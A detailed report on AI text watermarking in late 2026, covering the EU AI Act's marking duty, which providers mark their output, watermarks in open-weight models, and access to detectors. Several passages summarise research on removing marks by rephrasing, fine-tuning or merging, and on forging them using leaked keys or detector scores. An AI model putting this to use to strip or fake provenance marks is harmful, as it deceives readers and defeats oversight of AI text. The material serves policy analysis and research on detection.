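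*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) suggests that resistance to watermarks would fall if people used them to monitor AI text in general rather than to identify individual cases. An employee has less to fear from an estimate that 30% of a company's reports contain AI text than from a test of one report. Anthropic says its watermark contains no information about the user, but this is less reassuring when a report or essay usually has its author's name on it. However, an editor could not use general monitoring to find out whether an AI wrote a particular article.

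## Meeting the EU marking duty: which models mark their text in late 2026

Most companies left their models' text unmarked while marking was voluntary. The EU's AI Act has required marking since August 2026, with some exceptions, and companies have complied in different ways. Whether the editor's article carries a watermark now depends on which model wrote it, when, through which product and sometimes in which country.

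### What Article 50(2) requires

Article 50(2) of the Act requires providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text to ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The European Commission (2026), in guidelines from 20 July, treats marking and detection as two obligations, so a provider that adds a watermark but offers no way to detect it does not comply.

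The Act does not require a watermark, and its recitals (the explanatory passages before the articles) also mention metadata, cryptographic proofs of origin, fingerprints and logging. With logging, a provider keeps copies of its model's output and compares later texts with them. Metadata is lost when someone copies plain text, so the realistic choices for a website article are watermarks and logging.

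The duty falls on whoever provides the AI system, which may not be the company that trained the model. A Berlin firm that sells a writing tool running on another company's model must make sure the tool's text carries a mark. The firm can rely on the model developer's watermark, but it is still responsible for showing that the watermark meets the legal requirements.

The marks and detectors must work accurately, survive changes to the content and be compatible with other providers' systems, but only "as far as this is technically feasible". Feasibility is judged by the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. According to the guidelines, a solution is feasible if providers can implement it with currently available technology. They need not adopt methods that are still experimental, but they cannot call a solution infeasible just because their own company lacks the resources.

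Google, Anthropic and OpenAI already mark text, so another large provider could hardly claim that marking is impossible. The feasibility clause probably also protects a provider whose watermark disappears when someone rewrites the text, because no available watermark reliably survives rewriting.

### Text that needs no mark

The Act exempts AI systems to the extent that they "perform an assistive function for standard editing" or do not substantially alter the user's input. The European Commission describes standard editing as preparing existing content for publication, such as by correcting grammar or formatting. It does not include changes that materially affect the meaning, style or intent. The Act also exempts systems that the law authorizes for fighting crime.

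A watermark cannot follow these distinctions closely, because the program that draws the tokens does not know whether the user asked for a translation or a new article. This table compares the Commission's examples with what a watermark in all of a model's output would do:

| Task | Does EU law require a mark? | Could a detector find the watermark? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correcting grammar | No | Rarely, because few words change |
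| Translating a person's article | No | Often, because the model chooses every word |
| Summarizing a report | Yes | Only if the summary is long enough |
| Rewriting an article's style and structure | Yes | Often |
| Writing source code | No | Less often than in prose |
| Writing an article from a prompt | Yes | Often |

The Next Web points out that grammar corrections are exempt from the EU marking duty and also leave little trace of the watermark. Translations are exempt too, but a reporter who drafts an article in Polish and has Claude translate it ends up with a strongly watermarked text. The exemption does not forbid marking, and Anthropic marks exempt text along with everything else, an approach that Ars Technica called "nuke it from orbit". A detected mark therefore does not show that the law required the text to be marked.

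The guidelines also exclude single words and captions, messages that only machines read, a model's intermediate reasoning, and some technical documents that stay inside a company. None of these exclusions would cover a 300-word article on a public website.

### The August and December deadlines

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. A later amendment, the Digital Omnibus, gave providers until 2 December to mark the output of systems already on the EU market before August. Ball (2026) notes in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that most chatbots people used that summer belonged to this group. Models launched on or after 2 August had to mark their output from the first day. So for four months, a company could lawfully offer one model that marked its text and another that did not.

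A provider that missed the December deadline risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). The 3% is higher for companies with turnover above €500 million.

Whether a text carries a watermark depends on when the model wrote it. An article that a model wrote in May without a watermark stays unmarked even if a website first posts it in December.

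### What the Code of Practice requires for text

The Act does not specify how a provider should mark text. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* gives the details. Independent experts Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) led the drafting, and the code was adopted on 10 June, according to Verfassungsblog (2026).

Companies that sign the code must mark text inside a file, such as a PDF, a Word document or an HTML page, with both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Free-form text, such as an answer in a chat window, needs only the watermark.

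Signatories may also log their models' output, but logging cannot replace the watermark. A company that has not signed could try to comply by logging alone, though it would have to persuade the authorities that this is adequate. A missing watermark therefore doesn't prove that the model's provider broke the law.

#### The 200-token threshold

The watermark is compulsory for free-form text longer than 200 tokens. Bontcheva and colleagues explain that shorter text often cannot carry one with even basic reliability, and expect the threshold to fall as methods improve.

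Bontcheva later gave a different reason, telling critics that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts and that the drafters discussed the threshold with major providers, according to a Euractiv report summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026). The evidence better supports the code's own reason, that short answers are hard to test for a watermark, since a distortion-free watermark does not make a short answer worse.

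The threshold probably has little effect on which tokens are marked. The length of an answer isn't known in advance, so the simplest solution is to mark every answer from its first token, and Anthropic marks all text from its supported models. The threshold has more effect on which texts a provider must be able to detect, since many product reviews, comments and social media posts fall below it.

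#### No maximum error rate

The code sets no minimum detection rate for watermarks and no maximum false positive rate. Signatories must measure their detectors' errors on texts of different lengths and subjects. They must also test what happens after someone swaps words, paraphrases the text or translates it into another language and back. They can use their own benchmarks until recognized ones exist.

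Even a watermark as fragile as textGrain was in OpenAI's editing test would not automatically breach the code. National market surveillance authorities can demand the test results and may judge the watermark inadequate, but they have no fixed numerical threshold to enforce. The duty can therefore increase the share of AI text that is watermarked when generated, but it does not ensure that much of that watermarked text will still be detectable on the web.

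The code also bars signatories from promoting tools that remove marks. It commits them to providing detectors, but they may restrict access to detectors for free-form text.

#### Legal status and signatories

Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must meet the Act's marking duty either way. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to show compliance. A company that signs can point to the code's measures, while one that doesn't must show that its own measures are adequate, and different national authorities will judge them case by case. Under the code's own terms, however, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

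The European Commission lists 95 signatories of the section on marking, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list, which the Commission keeps updating. The total is a poor measure of how much text carries a watermark because it includes companies that mainly generate images or video, such as Black Forest Labs and Synthesia, as well as the airline Lufthansa.

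### The narrower duty to label

Readers cannot see a machine-readable mark, so Article 50(4) separately requires some publishers to tell them that AI was used. This requirement covers text "published with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". It does not apply to an AI-written novel or advertisement, or to a news article that a person has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility.

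When a label is needed, Bontcheva and colleagues require signatories to display the letters "AI" in a clear place, such as near the headline. Readers must be able to notice the label without clicking.

The exemption for reviewed text is easy to claim. Media companies that follow editorial standards can rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories need a review policy and must publish contact details for whoever holds editorial responsibility, but they don't have to document the review of each article. Outsiders can't check how closely anyone read the text.

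Providers have to mark AI-generated text on any topic, including recipes and love letters, even if a human editor later reviews it. The labelling duty is narrower: it covers only public-interest topics and has an exception for human review. In an article for CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, Anda Bologa mixes up the two duties and applies these limits to marking.

A detector may find Claude's watermark in an unlabelled article about a local election even though the website complied fully with the law by having a staff member review the text.

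### Which providers mark their text

This table shows the situation in early December 2026. "Not known" means that no public statement settles the point.

| Provider | Method | Products and regions | Default or opt-in | Start | Known exceptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | SynthID-Text | Gemini; regions not known | Default | 2024 | Some Google AI text has no mark; which text is not known |
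| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text | Claude apps, Claude Code, API and cloud partners, worldwide | Default | August 2026; older models later | Partial support for four older models; Sonnet 4.6 with changed sampling settings |
| OpenAI | textGrain | ChatGPT and Codex in the EU; API worldwide | Default for eligible EU users; opt-in for the API | October 2026 | Only some API models; eligibility rules not known |
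| Meta | Not known (TextSeal is published research) | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Microsoft | Not known for its own products | Claude text in Microsoft Foundry carries Anthropic's mark | Default for Claude text; otherwise not known | Not known | Not known |
| Mistral | Keyrings | Not known | Not known | Method published 2 December 2026; use in products not known | Not known |
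| xAI | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| DeepSeek | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Alibaba | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |

#### Google

Google has marked text longer than any other provider but has published less than Anthropic about what its marking covers. The Australian magazine Information Age reports that Google embeds SynthID in "most" of its AI-generated text, so it is unclear which products or settings produce unmarked text. In mid-August, The Next Web wrote that Google had not introduced text marking specifically for the EU rules. Google may regard its existing watermark as sufficient. It has also released its text watermarking code for use with Hugging Face's software, as InfoQ notes, so smaller providers don't have to develop their own method.

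#### Anthropic

Anthropic has documented the broadest watermark coverage of any company. It says it watermarks text from its apps, coding tool and developer API, and from Claude on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms. According to The Next Web, the company says it marks text worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit marking to one region.

The gaps are mainly in older models. Anthropic's list has separate columns for text from its own products, text from cloud partners, and metadata in files. Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 support only one of the three. Sonnet 4.6 supports all three, but changing the sampling settings can make its text watermark unreliable. On Amazon's service, text watermarks for Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 were due to be completed by 10 November.

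The start date is also unclear. The Next Web says marking began on 2 August, but on 14 August Anthropic wrote that "future Claude models" would carry the watermark. Anthropic has since extended it to older models without giving a date for each. An article that Claude wrote in September could therefore be unmarked even if the same model marks its text now.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI announced its text watermark on 5 October. Rijo reports that text from ChatGPT and Codex would begin to carry it "over the coming weeks" for eligible users in the EU, on both free and paid plans. OpenAI did not explain what makes a user or a text eligible, and it is not known whether the rollout was complete by 2 December. The company chose not to mark text everywhere by default because, it said, a regional start gave it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback."

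In OpenAI's API, the watermark is off by default. Customers in any country can switch it on for certain models, which OpenAI has not named. Many writing tools run on another company's model. If the Berlin firm's tool uses OpenAI's API, for example, the firm has to switch the watermark on or find another way to comply. OpenAI was also working with cloud companies to mark text from its models on their platforms.

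Suppose four people each ask for the same 300-word travel article in late November:

- One uses ChatGPT in Paris. The article probably carries a watermark, if the rollout has reached this user.
- One uses ChatGPT in Chicago, and the article has no watermark.
- One uses a current Claude model in Chicago, and the article has a watermark.
- One uses a tool in Berlin that runs on OpenAI's API. The article has a watermark only if the tool's maker has switched it on.

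All four articles can appear on the same website, where nothing shows which is which.

#### Providers that have published less

Mistral published Keyrings on the day the transition period ended, which suggests that it developed the method for the deadline. It also tested the method under speculative decoding, as a live service would need. It is not known which Mistral products use Keyrings.

Meta and Microsoft committed to marking text when they signed the code, but a signature is weaker evidence than a description of a working system. Meta's researchers have developed TextSeal and TextSeal2, and InfoQ reports that the company attaches C2PA metadata to synthetic media. Neither fact shows that answers from Meta's assistant carry a text watermark. Microsoft's cloud customers get Claude's watermark when they use Claude, but only Anthropic's detector can find it. It is not known whether text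 from Microsoft's own Copilot carries a mark.

xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed. The legal duty still applies to the AI systems they offer in the EU, but they have not committed to the code's watermark and could choose another method. An editor cannot infer from the law alone that text from Grok, xAI's chatbot, contains a watermark.

Six large companies have committed to marking text, but only Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have said which of their products carry a text watermark. For the other three, the editor does not know whether there is a watermark to test for.

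### China and California

China requires both visible and hidden labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video, CEPA reports, so its rules are broader than the EU's in this respect. For text, the visible label is a notice to readers, and the hidden label goes in the file's metadata. The rules encourage watermarks but do not require them.

Readers can use a visible notice without a key, detector or permission. But anyone can delete a sentence such as "AI generated this text", and copying the paragraphs leaves the metadata behind, so a detector then has nothing to find. China does not require text watermarks, which may be one reason why there is so little public information about Chinese developers' use of them.

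South Korea gives providers more choice. They must clearly label deepfakes, but can use a watermark, a pop-up or a notice in the interface for other AI-generated material.

California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio, but not text. Large providers must embed information about the origin of such content and offer tools for detecting it. The publication Indicator reports that the act applies to providers that are accessible in California and have at least 1 million users. Unlike the EU's marking duty, the act has no transition period.

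The United States has no federal watermarking requirement. California requires OpenAI to mark images made with ChatGPT, but OpenAI can leave an essay from the same conversation unmarked. The EU duty affects text generated in California only when a company chooses to apply its watermark worldwide, as Anthropic did.

### Should the law require marks in text?

Supporters of the EU duty argue that people can no longer tell AI-generated content from human work by looking at it. The European Commission expects marks to help readers, regulators, researchers, journalists, search engines and online platforms. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, already requires very large platforms to reduce risks such as disinformation, and these platforms could use the marks to find AI-generated posts in bulk.

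Platforms could plausibly use watermark detectors to check posts in bulk, but a 1% false positive rate would mean about 10,000 false alarms per million unmarked posts. They would need stricter thresholds, and would then miss more marked short posts.

The duty has changed what companies do. Google was the only large company known to mark text before 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI both say their text watermarks are a response to the AI Act. Indicator similarly found that some companies promised to add watermarks to images and video only after the Californian and EU laws took effect. Because the duty covers every major provider, companies also have less reason to fear losing users to rivals that don't mark their text.

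Critics reply that more marking does not necessarily mean better information. Writing for CEPA, Bologa shares OpenAI's earlier concern about people who write in a second language. If they use AI to polish the prose in which they report their own research, the text can end up with a strong watermark. Bologa cites a Carnegie Mellon study of graduate students in which AI cut average writing time by 65% and improved quality, with larger gains for those using English as a second language. The people who benefit most from this help may also be the most likely to be suspected because of a watermark.

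Bologa supports marking fake photographs and recordings because they mislead people into believing an event happened. Text is usually different because a written claim that a politician took a bribe is not evidence the way a video would be. But some text deceives by seeming to come from a person. A hundred AI-written hotel reviews are persuasive because readers believe a hundred guests wrote them. Hotel reviews are often shorter than 200 tokens, however, so the duty is weakest in one of the cases where it would be most useful.

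CREATe, a copyright research centre in Glasgow, argues that watermarks like Google's and Anthropic's flag some text they shouldn't and miss some they should catch. The translated Polish article is an example of the first problem, and a paraphrased AI-written article is an example of the second. More robust watermarks could reduce the second problem but would make the first worse, because they would also be easier to detect in text that a model had only polished.

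Another objection is that only machines can read the marks. Ball calls this "Machine-Only Transparency" and notes that a provider can fully comply with Article 50(2) while the person looking at the content learns nothing from the mark. Scott Aaronson, who invented the Gumbel-max watermark, shares part of this concern. *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (Byrne, 2026) reports that he was "gratified" that the law passed but "disappointed" that the public has no effective detection tools.

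This is a strong objection to the current situation, but not to marking itself. Providers could open their detectors later, and the code allows them to restrict access only until more reliable detectors exist. But they can't watermark text that is already on the web, so they have to start marking text before detectors are ready for everyone if the marks are ever going to be useful to the public.

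However, waiting has a downside for users. Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, whom Uuk cites, points to evidence that engagement drops significantly once people know that AI generated the content. Publishers therefore have a financial reason to remove marks or use unmarked models, while people with nothing to hide are more likely to leave the marks in place. A duty that mostly exposes these people could discourage openness about AI.

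The harm this does depends largely on what people infer from a mark. The Commission's guidelines state that a mark should not influence a platform's decision on whether content is illegal. Article 50 has no comparable rule for an employer who finds a watermark in a job application or a university that finds one in an essay.

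## Text that no provider has marked: open-weight models and other gaps

Even if every company that has promised to mark its text did so without fail, much of the AI-written text on the web would have no watermark. It comes from four main sources:

- Models wrote some of it before marking began, including the articles that ChatGPT wrote between late 2022 and October 2026.
- Some comes from regions and products where marking is off, such as ChatGPT outside the EU, or tools built on OpenAI's API whose makers have not opted in.
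- Some comes from providers beyond the practical reach of EU law. Bontcheva and colleagues ask signatories of the EU code to mark the output of systems they offer in the EU. The AI Act can also apply to a foreign provider if people use its output there, but a company that sells a writing tool only in Brazil has little reason to fear a European regulator.
- The rest comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

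Old text will become a smaller part of the web, and OpenAI could extend its default to other regions. Open-weight models are a more lasting problem, because their developers do not control how other people generate text with them.

### Whoever runs the model decides

Green lists, Gumbel-max sampling and SynthID-Text act when a program draws the next token. A company that runs its own model controls that program. Someone who downloads a model gets its weights, the billions of numbers from which it computes probabilities, and can use any sampling program. In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) point out that such a user can draw tokens from the model's own probabilities. This takes no skill, because there is no watermark to remove.

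Hosting companies also run open models and sell access to them. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines a hundred companies offering the same open model, such as one from DeepSeek, each marking the output with its own key. Someone checking a social media post would then have to query a hundred detectors.

If a hundred detectors each had a 1% false positive rate and their errors were independent, a text by a human author would set off at least one of them 63% of the time. To bring the combined rate down to about 1%, each detector would need a rate of 0.01%. For the editor's 400-token article, with Gumbel-max sampling, this stricter rate raises the detection threshold from 448 to about 479. Marked text with 0.5 nats of entropy per token averages at least 529, so a typical marked article would still be detected. Checking a hundred keys is therefore statistically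 manageable, but getting a hundred companies to mark their text and answer queries is harder. Signatories of the EU code must make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027, but a host that has not signed may not have a detector.

Some of the hundred companies may also leave the watermark off. The same model would then produce both marked and unmarked text, and nothing in an article shows which host it came from. Hof could not find a clear count of the companies that host open models, but guesses that there are hundreds. Two well-known lists share only about half their entries, and both leave out smaller hosts. No list includes people who run a model on their own laptop.

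### Putting the watermark into the weights

If a developer wants an open model to produce watermarked text no matter who runs it, they have to change the weights so that ordinary sampling produces the watermark. Researchers have tried two main ways of doing this.

#### Imitating a watermarked model

In this approach, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher, whose output carries a watermark. In the earlier weather example, a green list can raise the probability of "grey" from 20% to 65%. The developer trains the student until its own probability for "grey" in that context is close to 65%. Even with ordinary sampling, the student then produces more green words than chance would, and the usual green-list detector can detect the excess. The developer can train the student on the teacher's finished texts or on its probabilities at every position.

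Watermarks are hard to learn because the student model has to learn an arbitrary rule about which words go with which context. Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *OpenMarkX* that this largely failed when the green list depended on two preceding tokens. Marked text then outscored unmarked text only 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Learned watermarks therefore usually depend on one preceding token or none. Gumbel-max sampling is also hard to imitate, and Gloaguen and colleagues left it out of their tests because imitating it makes the student's text much worse.

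For their own method, OpenMark, Xue and colleagues train the rule together with the model instead of fixing it in advance, so that the rule adapts to patterns the model can learn. The detector then uses the learned rule.

#### Changing the parameters directly

A developer can also watermark a model by editing its weights, without training it to imitate anything. GaussMark, as *MarkTune* (2025) describes it, uses a key to generate random noise and adds the noise to some of the weights. The detector calculates which small changes to those weights would make a text more probable. If those changes resemble the noise, the text probably came from the marked model.

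*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) changes only the model's last layer, which computes a score for each token. The change works like a set of green lists, and the meaning of the preceding text determines which list applies. The detector compares the text's probability under the published model with its probability under the original.

The developer has to keep the original weights secret, because anyone with both versions could subtract one from the other and find the watermark. OpenStamp therefore cannot protect a model whose unmarked weights are already public.

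### Detection and quality before anyone changes the model

In tests on two small models from 2023, Bakshi and colleagues detected nearly all 200-token passages at a false positive rate of 0.1%. After another language model paraphrased the passages, they detected 91% from one model and 79% from the other at a false positive rate of 1%. Meta's token-based watermarks survived paraphrasing in only 3–6% of cases, but Meta used a stricter threshold and a different paraphrasing model, so the comparison is rough.

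OpenStamp's score has no known distribution for unmarked text, so a threshold is reliable only for texts like those used to set it, as with SynthID-Text's Bayesian detector. Xue and colleagues also had to set OpenMark's threshold from sample texts, but they then tested it on new ones. With a target false-positive rate of 1%, OpenMark flagged 1.06% of human-written passages, 1.28% of unmarked passages from the same base model and 0.82% of passages from another model. It detected 92% of marked passages.

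The OpenMark watermark lowered accuracy on four standard benchmarks by at most 0.43 percentage points. In a test where a model worked as an agent, however, the watermark lowered accuracy by 8.4% in relative terms, perhaps because an agent takes several steps and a mistake in one can spoil the next.

A developer also cannot replace the key once people have downloaded the weights. If someone works out the pattern, every copy of the model keeps using it.

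### What further training does to the watermark

People often change open models after downloading them. They fine-tune them, which means training them further on their own material. They merge models by combining their weights, and they quantize them, storing the weights less precisely to save memory. Gloaguen and colleagues found that quantization hardly affects watermarks, but fine-tuning and merging can do great damage:

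| Test | Watermark | Change to the model | Target false positive rate | Detection before | Detection after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | Imitated green list | 4-bit quantization | 5% | 99% | 98–99% |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | Imitated green list | 500 steps of training on web text | 5% | 99% | 35% |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | GaussMark | 500 steps of training on web text | 5% | 99% | 48% |
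| Xue and colleagues | OpenMark | 1,500 steps of training on math | 1% | 92% | 17% |
| Bakshi and colleagues | OpenStamp | Training to follow instructions; tested on news-like text | 1% | about 100% | 100% |
| Bakshi and colleagues | OpenStamp | Training to follow instructions; tested on answers | 1% | – | 70% |

OpenStamp's two results differ because a watermark weakens fastest in the kind of text that the new training covers. The 70% is probably more relevant to web articles than the 100%, since people usually generate articles by giving a model instructions.

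In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in models trained to imitate green-list watermarks. After they fine-tuned the models on math or German, the detection rate fell from about 98% to 15–25% on the kind of text used for fine-tuning and to 28–40% on other text. Merging a model marked with GaussMark in equal parts with an unmarked model cut the detection rate from 89% to 34%.

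People can do all of this without intending to hide their use of AI. A travel website that fine-tuned an open model to match the style of its own articles could erase most of the watermark without knowing it was there. Scharff and colleagues count more than 40,000 merged models on the sharing site Hugging Face alone.

An experiment by Xue and colleagues suggests why fine-tuning weakens a watermark so much. Ordinary text contains no excess of green words, so training on it moves the model back toward its original word choices. The watermark survived when they fine-tuned a marked model on watermarked text instead, but detection fell sharply when they used text with an excess of red words.

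Developers can make the watermark more durable. Scharff and colleagues simulate a merge at every training step and train the model so that the merged version also keeps the watermark. With one common merging method, this raised detection by 25 percentage points on average. Gloaguen and colleagues trained a small model to imitate a watermarked teacher, using 9 billion tokens instead of about 40 million. After 2,500 steps of further training on web text, detection at a 1% false positive rate was 63%, compared with 47% for the shorter training. When they trained a model this way from scratch, detection was still 91% after the same amount of training on math, compared with 48%. But building a large model this way would be expensive, and it is unclear whether it would show the same gains.

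Even a perfectly durable watermark would cover only new models. Unmarked models that people have already downloaded will keep working, and some of them are good enough to write a 300-word travel article.

### What the EU code asks of open-weight developers

Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025) reports that an early draft of the EU code, from December 2025, suggested that open-weight models carry marks "encoded in the weights during training".

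In the final version, Bontcheva and colleagues ask for much less. They encourage model developers to build in watermarking and provide a detector before releasing a model, but they define "encouraged" as purely voluntary. The code also does not specify that the watermark must be in the weights, so a developer could put it in sampling software that users can switch off. Signatories must normally forbid users to remove metadata, but for open-source models a note in the documentation is enough.

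If the Berlin firm runs its writing tool on a downloaded model, the firm still has the legal duty to mark the text, even though the developer who published the weights had no such duty. Putting the duty on the firm makes sense as long as ordinary fine-tuning can erase a watermark from the weights. But this leaves out people who run a model themselves and hosts that ignore the rules.

### Watermarks that spread through training

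A watermark can also enter a model's weights by accident. Developers often train models on text from other models, and if that text carries a watermark, the new model can pick up some of the pattern. Meta's researchers call such a watermark "radioactive" in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024).

If this effect were strong enough, watermarks from Claude or Gemini could spread to open models trained on their output, and detectors could identify those models' text even though nobody deliberately marked it.

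Sander, Chang and colleagues tested the effect with TextSeal in three steps:

1. A teacher model with 14 billion parameters wrote watermarked solutions to 5,000 math problems. The team kept 2,352 solutions that were correct and not too repetitive.
2. They trained a student model with 3 billion parameters on these solutions. Its score on a math benchmark rose from 64.5% to 79.9%. A student trained on unmarked solutions reached 75.5%.
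3. They fed the solutions back into the student and recorded which token it considered most likely at each position. They then used the key to score these predictions.

The student's predictions clearly favored tokens with high keyed numbers. An unweighted sum of the scores gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁸⁴, and weighting by entropy lowered it to about 10⁻¹¹⁰. Gumbel-max sampling and SynthID-Text also left clear traces in their students.

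These p-values are tiny because the test was large, scoring between 1.4 and 2.2 million tokens per method. The plain-sum result is about 19 standard deviations above chance. With an equally strong trace, the editor's 400-token article would score only about 0.3 standard deviations above chance, compared with 6.5 for a directly marked article. A detector with a 1% false positive rate would flag an article with this weaker trace about 2% of the time. The text would have to be roughly 20,000 to 30,000 tokens long for the average score to reach the detector's threshold.

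Even this estimate is probably too optimistic for a web page. The team tested the student model on the same solutions it had learned from, where the trace should be strongest, and they needed its weights. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* also describes a test that uses only a model's output, but that test looks for contexts that are common in the original watermarked text. An investigator can collect enough of these contexts by querying the suspect model many times, but an editor has only one article.

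Transfer can be much stronger under favorable conditions. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tests a watermark for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their specialized parts for each token. When a student model was trained on 40,000 marked texts (about 20 million tokens), the detector flagged 79–81% of its output, depending on the teacher. It flagged 1.3–1.4% of the output from students trained on unmarked text.

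So a watermark can pass into a new model's ordinary output, but in that experiment every training text carried the same watermark. A commercial developer is more likely to train on a mix of human writing, unmarked AI text and text from several providers with different keys. Later fine-tuning could weaken any watermark that remained.

A strong transfer would also make results harder to interpret, because a detector for one company's watermark would flag text from another company's model.

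The effect is more useful for checking whether someone has copied a model. A company can test a competitor's model with millions of tokens, and the competitor may not notice the watermark in its training data. In *Watermark Basins* (2026), student models trained on TextSeal solutions with 100 different keys did about as well at math as a student model trained on unmarked solutions.

### How much AI text has no watermark

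There is no good basis for estimating coverage, the share of AI-written text that carried a watermark when a model generated it. The figures for open models don't measure how much text the models produce. Gloaguen and colleagues cite almost 200,000 models on Hugging Face with more than 200 million downloads, but a downloaded model may generate no text at all or enough to fill thousands of websites. Hof's guess of hundreds of hosts also doesn't cover how much text each one produces.

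Estimating how much new AI text is watermarked would require at least two numbers, the share that comes from providers with a watermark and the share of those providers' text generated with marking on. If, for illustration, each were between 50% and 90%, coverage could be anywhere from 25% to 81%, a wider range than for either number alone.

Figures on how much people use each model would help estimate the share of AI-written web text that is watermarked, but they would not be enough, because much of what chatbots write is private, such as emails and answers to personal questions. Someone who publishes thousands of product reviews may prefer a cheap open model, so unmarked text could be more common on the web than in AI use as a whole. The share also depends on the age of the pages. It would be far lower in a sample of AI-written articles from 2024 than in one from December 2026.

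## Getting access to a detector and guarding against forged marks

A watermark in the editor's article is useful only if someone tests for it, and the test requires the provider's secret key. As of December 2026, most readers cannot run that test, even on text from companies that mark everything their models write.

### Who can check a text in December 2026

| Provider | Who may use the text detector | How to get access | What it returns |
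| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | Not known; the public SynthID site covers photos, video and audio | Not known | Not known |
| Anthropic | Regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organizations, EU civil society groups, and companies that must check their own Claude output | Request form for a private preview | Whether the text carries a supported Claude mark |
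| OpenAI | Approved researchers and expert organizations | Application, decided case by case | Whether the text carries an OpenAI mark |
| Mistral | Not known | Not known | Not known |

It is unclear whether anyone outside Google can test a text for Gemini's watermark. Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, announced on 7 October that anyone could now use Google's SynthID Detector to check "online content". But Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, lists only photos, video and audio. Google's published watermarking code doesn't help outsiders test for the watermark, because it doesn't include Gemini's key.

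The detector was still in private preview on 6 November, according to Timewell (2026), though Anthropic says it plans to widen access. Anthropic's free public checker only reads the signed metadata in files, so it can't test a paragraph copied from a website.

OpenAI began taking applications for access to its detector on 5 October. Rijo reports that the detector doesn't identify the user or reveal the prompt. It is unclear whether a newspaper counts as an expert organization.

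An editor at a news organization could therefore probably check the article for Claude's mark and possibly for OpenAI's. There is no known way to check for Gemini's, although Google has been marking text the longest. A private reader can't check for any of them. Scott Aaronson had this gap in mind when he told Byrne he was disappointed by the lack of effective public tools.

The restrictions may be temporary. Goedecke (2026), in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, expects the EU rules to eventually let every EU citizen check text for free. The EU code lets companies restrict their text detectors until more reliable ones exist, so the timing depends on how quickly detectors improve.

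### Why providers keep keys and detectors closed

The key has to stay secret because, as Hof explains, someone who has it can remove the mark with very few changes or put it into text that a person wrote. After a leak, a detector's result means little either way, since the mark may have been deliberately removed or forged. The provider can switch to a new key, but all the text it marked earlier still carries the old pattern, which outsiders can now imitate.

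A provider can let people run a detector without showing them the key, but the results can still help them remove the mark. Xiang Li, textGrain's first author, told 樊 that unlimited access would let people rewrite a text and resubmit it until the mark was gone. If OpenAI widens access, Li wants limits on who can use the detector and how often, along with rules for interpreting the results.

Secrecy also puts people at a disadvantage when someone else tests their writing. *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, a law firm's guide, points out that nobody can independently confirm a provider's result. Suppose a publisher with access to Anthropic's detector tells a freelance writer that an article carries Claude's mark. The writer can't rerun the test, try it on an earlier draft or find out how close the score was to the threshold. Students apparently can't apply for access to the detector either,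 although their schools can.

### How much a public detector would help attackers

Until recently, researchers mostly assumed that a public detector would be dangerous. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026), a study done at Meta, measured the danger. It used 1,000 questions with answers by people and by a watermarked open-weight model. Attackers tried to remove the mark from the model's answers, which averaged 360 tokens, and to forge it in the human answers, which averaged 220. The detector's target false positive rate was 0.1%.

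This table gives the range of success rates across four watermarks, two based on Gumbel-max sampling and two on green lists:

| What the attacker can see | Forging a mark | Removing a mark by changing up to 10% of the text | Removing a mark by rephrasing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0–0.4% | 2–34% | 70–95% |
| A yes-or-no verdict | 0.1–1.1% | 2–40% | 81–99% |
| A score for every token | 1–79% | 16–99% | 99.5–100% |

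Showing token scores in a detector is too risky because it makes some watermarks practical to forge. Milis and colleagues found that showing only the p-value is almost as bad. Highlighting suspicious passages would give an honest editor more information, but it would also give forgers much of what they need.

The yes-or-no verdict, by contrast, gave forgers almost no help. It did help people remove the mark, since they could stop as soon as the verdict changed and so damage the text less. But rephrasing already worked at least 70% of the time without a detector, and the verdict added only between 4 and 11 percentage points. Li's concern is justified, but it is a fairly weak reason for keeping a yes-or-no detector from the public, because someone determined to remove a mark doesn't need one.

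Milis and colleagues attacked their own versions of the watermarks on open-weight models, so their results may not hold for the systems behind Gemini, Claude or ChatGPT. Their attackers with a yes-or-no verdict also made a limited number of queries, so the results don't show that a detector without query limits would be equally safe. Such limits are practical, at least for media other than text. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that Google's public site bars bulk queries. The same rule would stop a social media platform from using such a site to check all its posts.

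### Forgery without a detector

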